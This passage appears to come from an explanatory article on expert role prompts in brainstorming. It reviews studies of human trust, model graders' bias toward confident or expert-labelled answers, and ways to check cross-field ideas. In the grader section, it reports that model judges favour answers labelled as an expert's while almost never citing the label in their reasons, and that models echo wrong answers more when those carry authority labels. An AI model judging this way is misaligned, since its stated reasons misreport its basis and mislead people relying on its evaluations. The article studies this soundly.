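Neither Abdullahi and colleagues nor Diep used prompts that combined fields, and neither counted invented references or missing steps in specialist reasoning. Feng and colleagues did combine fields, but they didn't check whether the science was sound. So none of these experiments shows how often a model given a biologist role gets the biology wrong in a mixed brainstorm. The risk may be higher there than in a single field, because few users can check claims from five professions.

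### How readers respond

To test whether an expert voice leads people to trust an answer too much, researchers would have to show them the same content with and without that voice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg did something close to this with 1,502 American adults, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. Participants read identically worded health advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

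On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources was not statistically significant, so a professional title didn't make people trust an AI more, at least when they knew it was an AI. This is somewhat reassuring for someone who types "you are a food chemist", because they also know the answer comes from an AI.

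The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched people's expectations scored 3.46, while equally accurate advice that went against them scored 3.12. In a brainstorm, a user may therefore accept a familiar idea because it sounds right and reject a useful idea from a distant field because it sounds wrong.

But the experiment varied only the label, while an expert role changes the wording. The evidence on wording is thinner. In *Do you trust the chatbot?*, Argot and fellow students at Aalborg University had 24 people answer trivia questions with a chatbot's help. People thought the chatbot was more competent when it sounded certain, but one participant reported losing trust "immediately" when it was too assertive. The study is too small to show how common that reaction is.

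In another experiment, *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot. They trusted it more when it displayed "thinking" that emphasised expertise than when it displayed no thinking. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emphasising expertise, because displaying any thinking might have raised trust.

People who receive the ideas second-hand are probably more likely to be misled than the person who wrote the prompt. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers judged research abstracts written by people or language models. One reader credited a model's text to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Another thought a human's abstract was probably a model's because its phrases were needlessly complicated. Telling colleagues that a frother design came from a model in the role of a chemist would at least keep them from crediting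 it to a human expert. It may not reduce their trust much either, since participants reported positive trust after learning who had written the abstracts, even when a model had written all of the text.

### Model graders and the sound of expertise

Many studies of role prompts use language models to judge the answers, so a bias toward expert style in those models could make roles look better than they are. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested for such a bias using 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5 was told to write a confident version and a hesitant version of each paper without changing the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed the two versions separately.

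All six models scored the confident version of a paper higher more often than the hesitant version, between 1.3 and 7 times as often. The effect was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers, the hesitant version higher for 6%, and both equally for the rest. It scored 21% of the papers high enough for acceptance only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the hesitant version.

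Most of this seems to be a penalty for hesitation. The hesitant versions scored lower than the original papers with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma3. But the hesitant versions contained about nine times as many hedges, such as "appears" and "may", as the originals. A careful reader might take that many hedges as a sign of weaker evidence, so the penalty may not be entirely bias.

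Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied the range and sophistication of the language while keeping the technical terms, but this had almost no effect, and no reviewer showed a significant preference. This suggests that an expert role would impress a model grader more through its assured tone than through elegant wording. However, the study didn't test added jargon, which an expert role usually brings.

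In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, judge pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, and swapped the descriptions of who had written them. The models favoured answers labelled as an expert's over the same answers labelled as an ordinary person's. They almost never mentioned the label when explaining their choices, so reading a model's reasons won't reveal this bias. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) similarly finds that in scientific, legal and medical tasks, models defer more to endorsements from sources with more expertise.

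This matters when one role reads another's answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions about common misconceptions, with or without seeing other answers first. A classifier estimated how strongly each new answer endorsed something false. The average score was 0.142 when models saw no other answers, 0.255 when all the other answers were wrong, and 0.397 when those wrong answers also carried a label of authority. The label made almost no difference when the other answers were right. Its effect on wrong answers may help explain how a single invented fact could spoil the panel of experts that Olea and colleagues tested.

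The obvious precaution is to remove names and roles before passing ideas to another agent or a grader, but this doesn't change the tone. A user could also have a model first rewrite every idea in the same plain style, so that the frother from the chemist prompt and the one from the plain prompt sound alike. That should reduce the advantage of sounding assured, though none of these studies tried it, and rewriting might lose an important detail.

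### Checking an idea from an unfamiliar field

For each idea worth pursuing, a user can ask the model for the mechanism and a test that could prove the idea wrong. Suppose the response to a chemical engineer prompt includes the claim that a frother will make longer-lasting foam by breaking the fat into smaller droplets. The model should be able to explain why smaller droplets help and suggest a simple comparison, such as frothing treated and untreated milk from the same carton and timing how long each foam lasts. If both foams collapse at the same time, the claim has failed, even if the explanation sounded good.

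The test matters more than the mechanism, because a model can produce a convincing explanation for a bad idea. In Dolan's article, Landrum asks whether a justification persuades people by its content or just by being there. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a copier if that person gave a reason, even a meaningless one. Asking for mechanisms and tests is reasonable, but the studies of expert roles don't measure whether it catches more bad ideas.

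Checking a claim against its source means opening the cited paper and finding the statement in it, since an invented reference can look as professional as a real one. Participants in the Aalborg study could see Google's top result and often used it to check the chatbot. But they tended to trust Google more even when both gave the same answer, so their trust didn't depend only on what they had checked. The study also used trivia questions, whose answers are much easier to look up than the behaviour of a new kind of frother.

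The evidence better supports asking the factual questions without a role. If a design depends on the temperature at which milk proteins lose their shape, the user can ask for that temperature in a fresh session with no role. Leaving out the role should do little harm, since expert roles rarely improve factual accuracy. The medical results also show that a role suited to one kind of case can bias answers in another. None of these studies tested the whole procedure of using roles for ideas and a plain prompt for facts, but Hu and colleagues trained a switch to apply roles selectively, which is based on the same reasoning.

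A person from the field is still the best check on specialist reasoning, but not a perfect one. Abdullahi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, compare anonymous answers written with and without a medical role. On safety, the clinicians preferred the answers with the medical role in 77.5% of the judgments in which they were at least 50% confident. On the quality of the reasoning, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments. This suggests that even doctors find it hard to judge medical reasoning just by reading it.

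The clinicians also didn't just repeat the model graders' verdicts. Abdullahi and colleagues chose the cases so that the graders unanimously preferred the medical role in half and the non-medical role in the other half. If the clinicians had always agreed with the graders, and had been equally confident about both halves, they would have chosen the medical role about 50% of the time instead of 77.5%. They may have noticed real advantages that the graders missed, or just liked answers that sounded like a colleague's.

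A reviewer will probably do better with a narrow question than with a request for a general opinion. For example, a food chemist can answer or test whether heating oat milk to 65 °C would make its foam last longer, but can only guess at the meaning of a model's claim that a frother "optimises protein dynamics".
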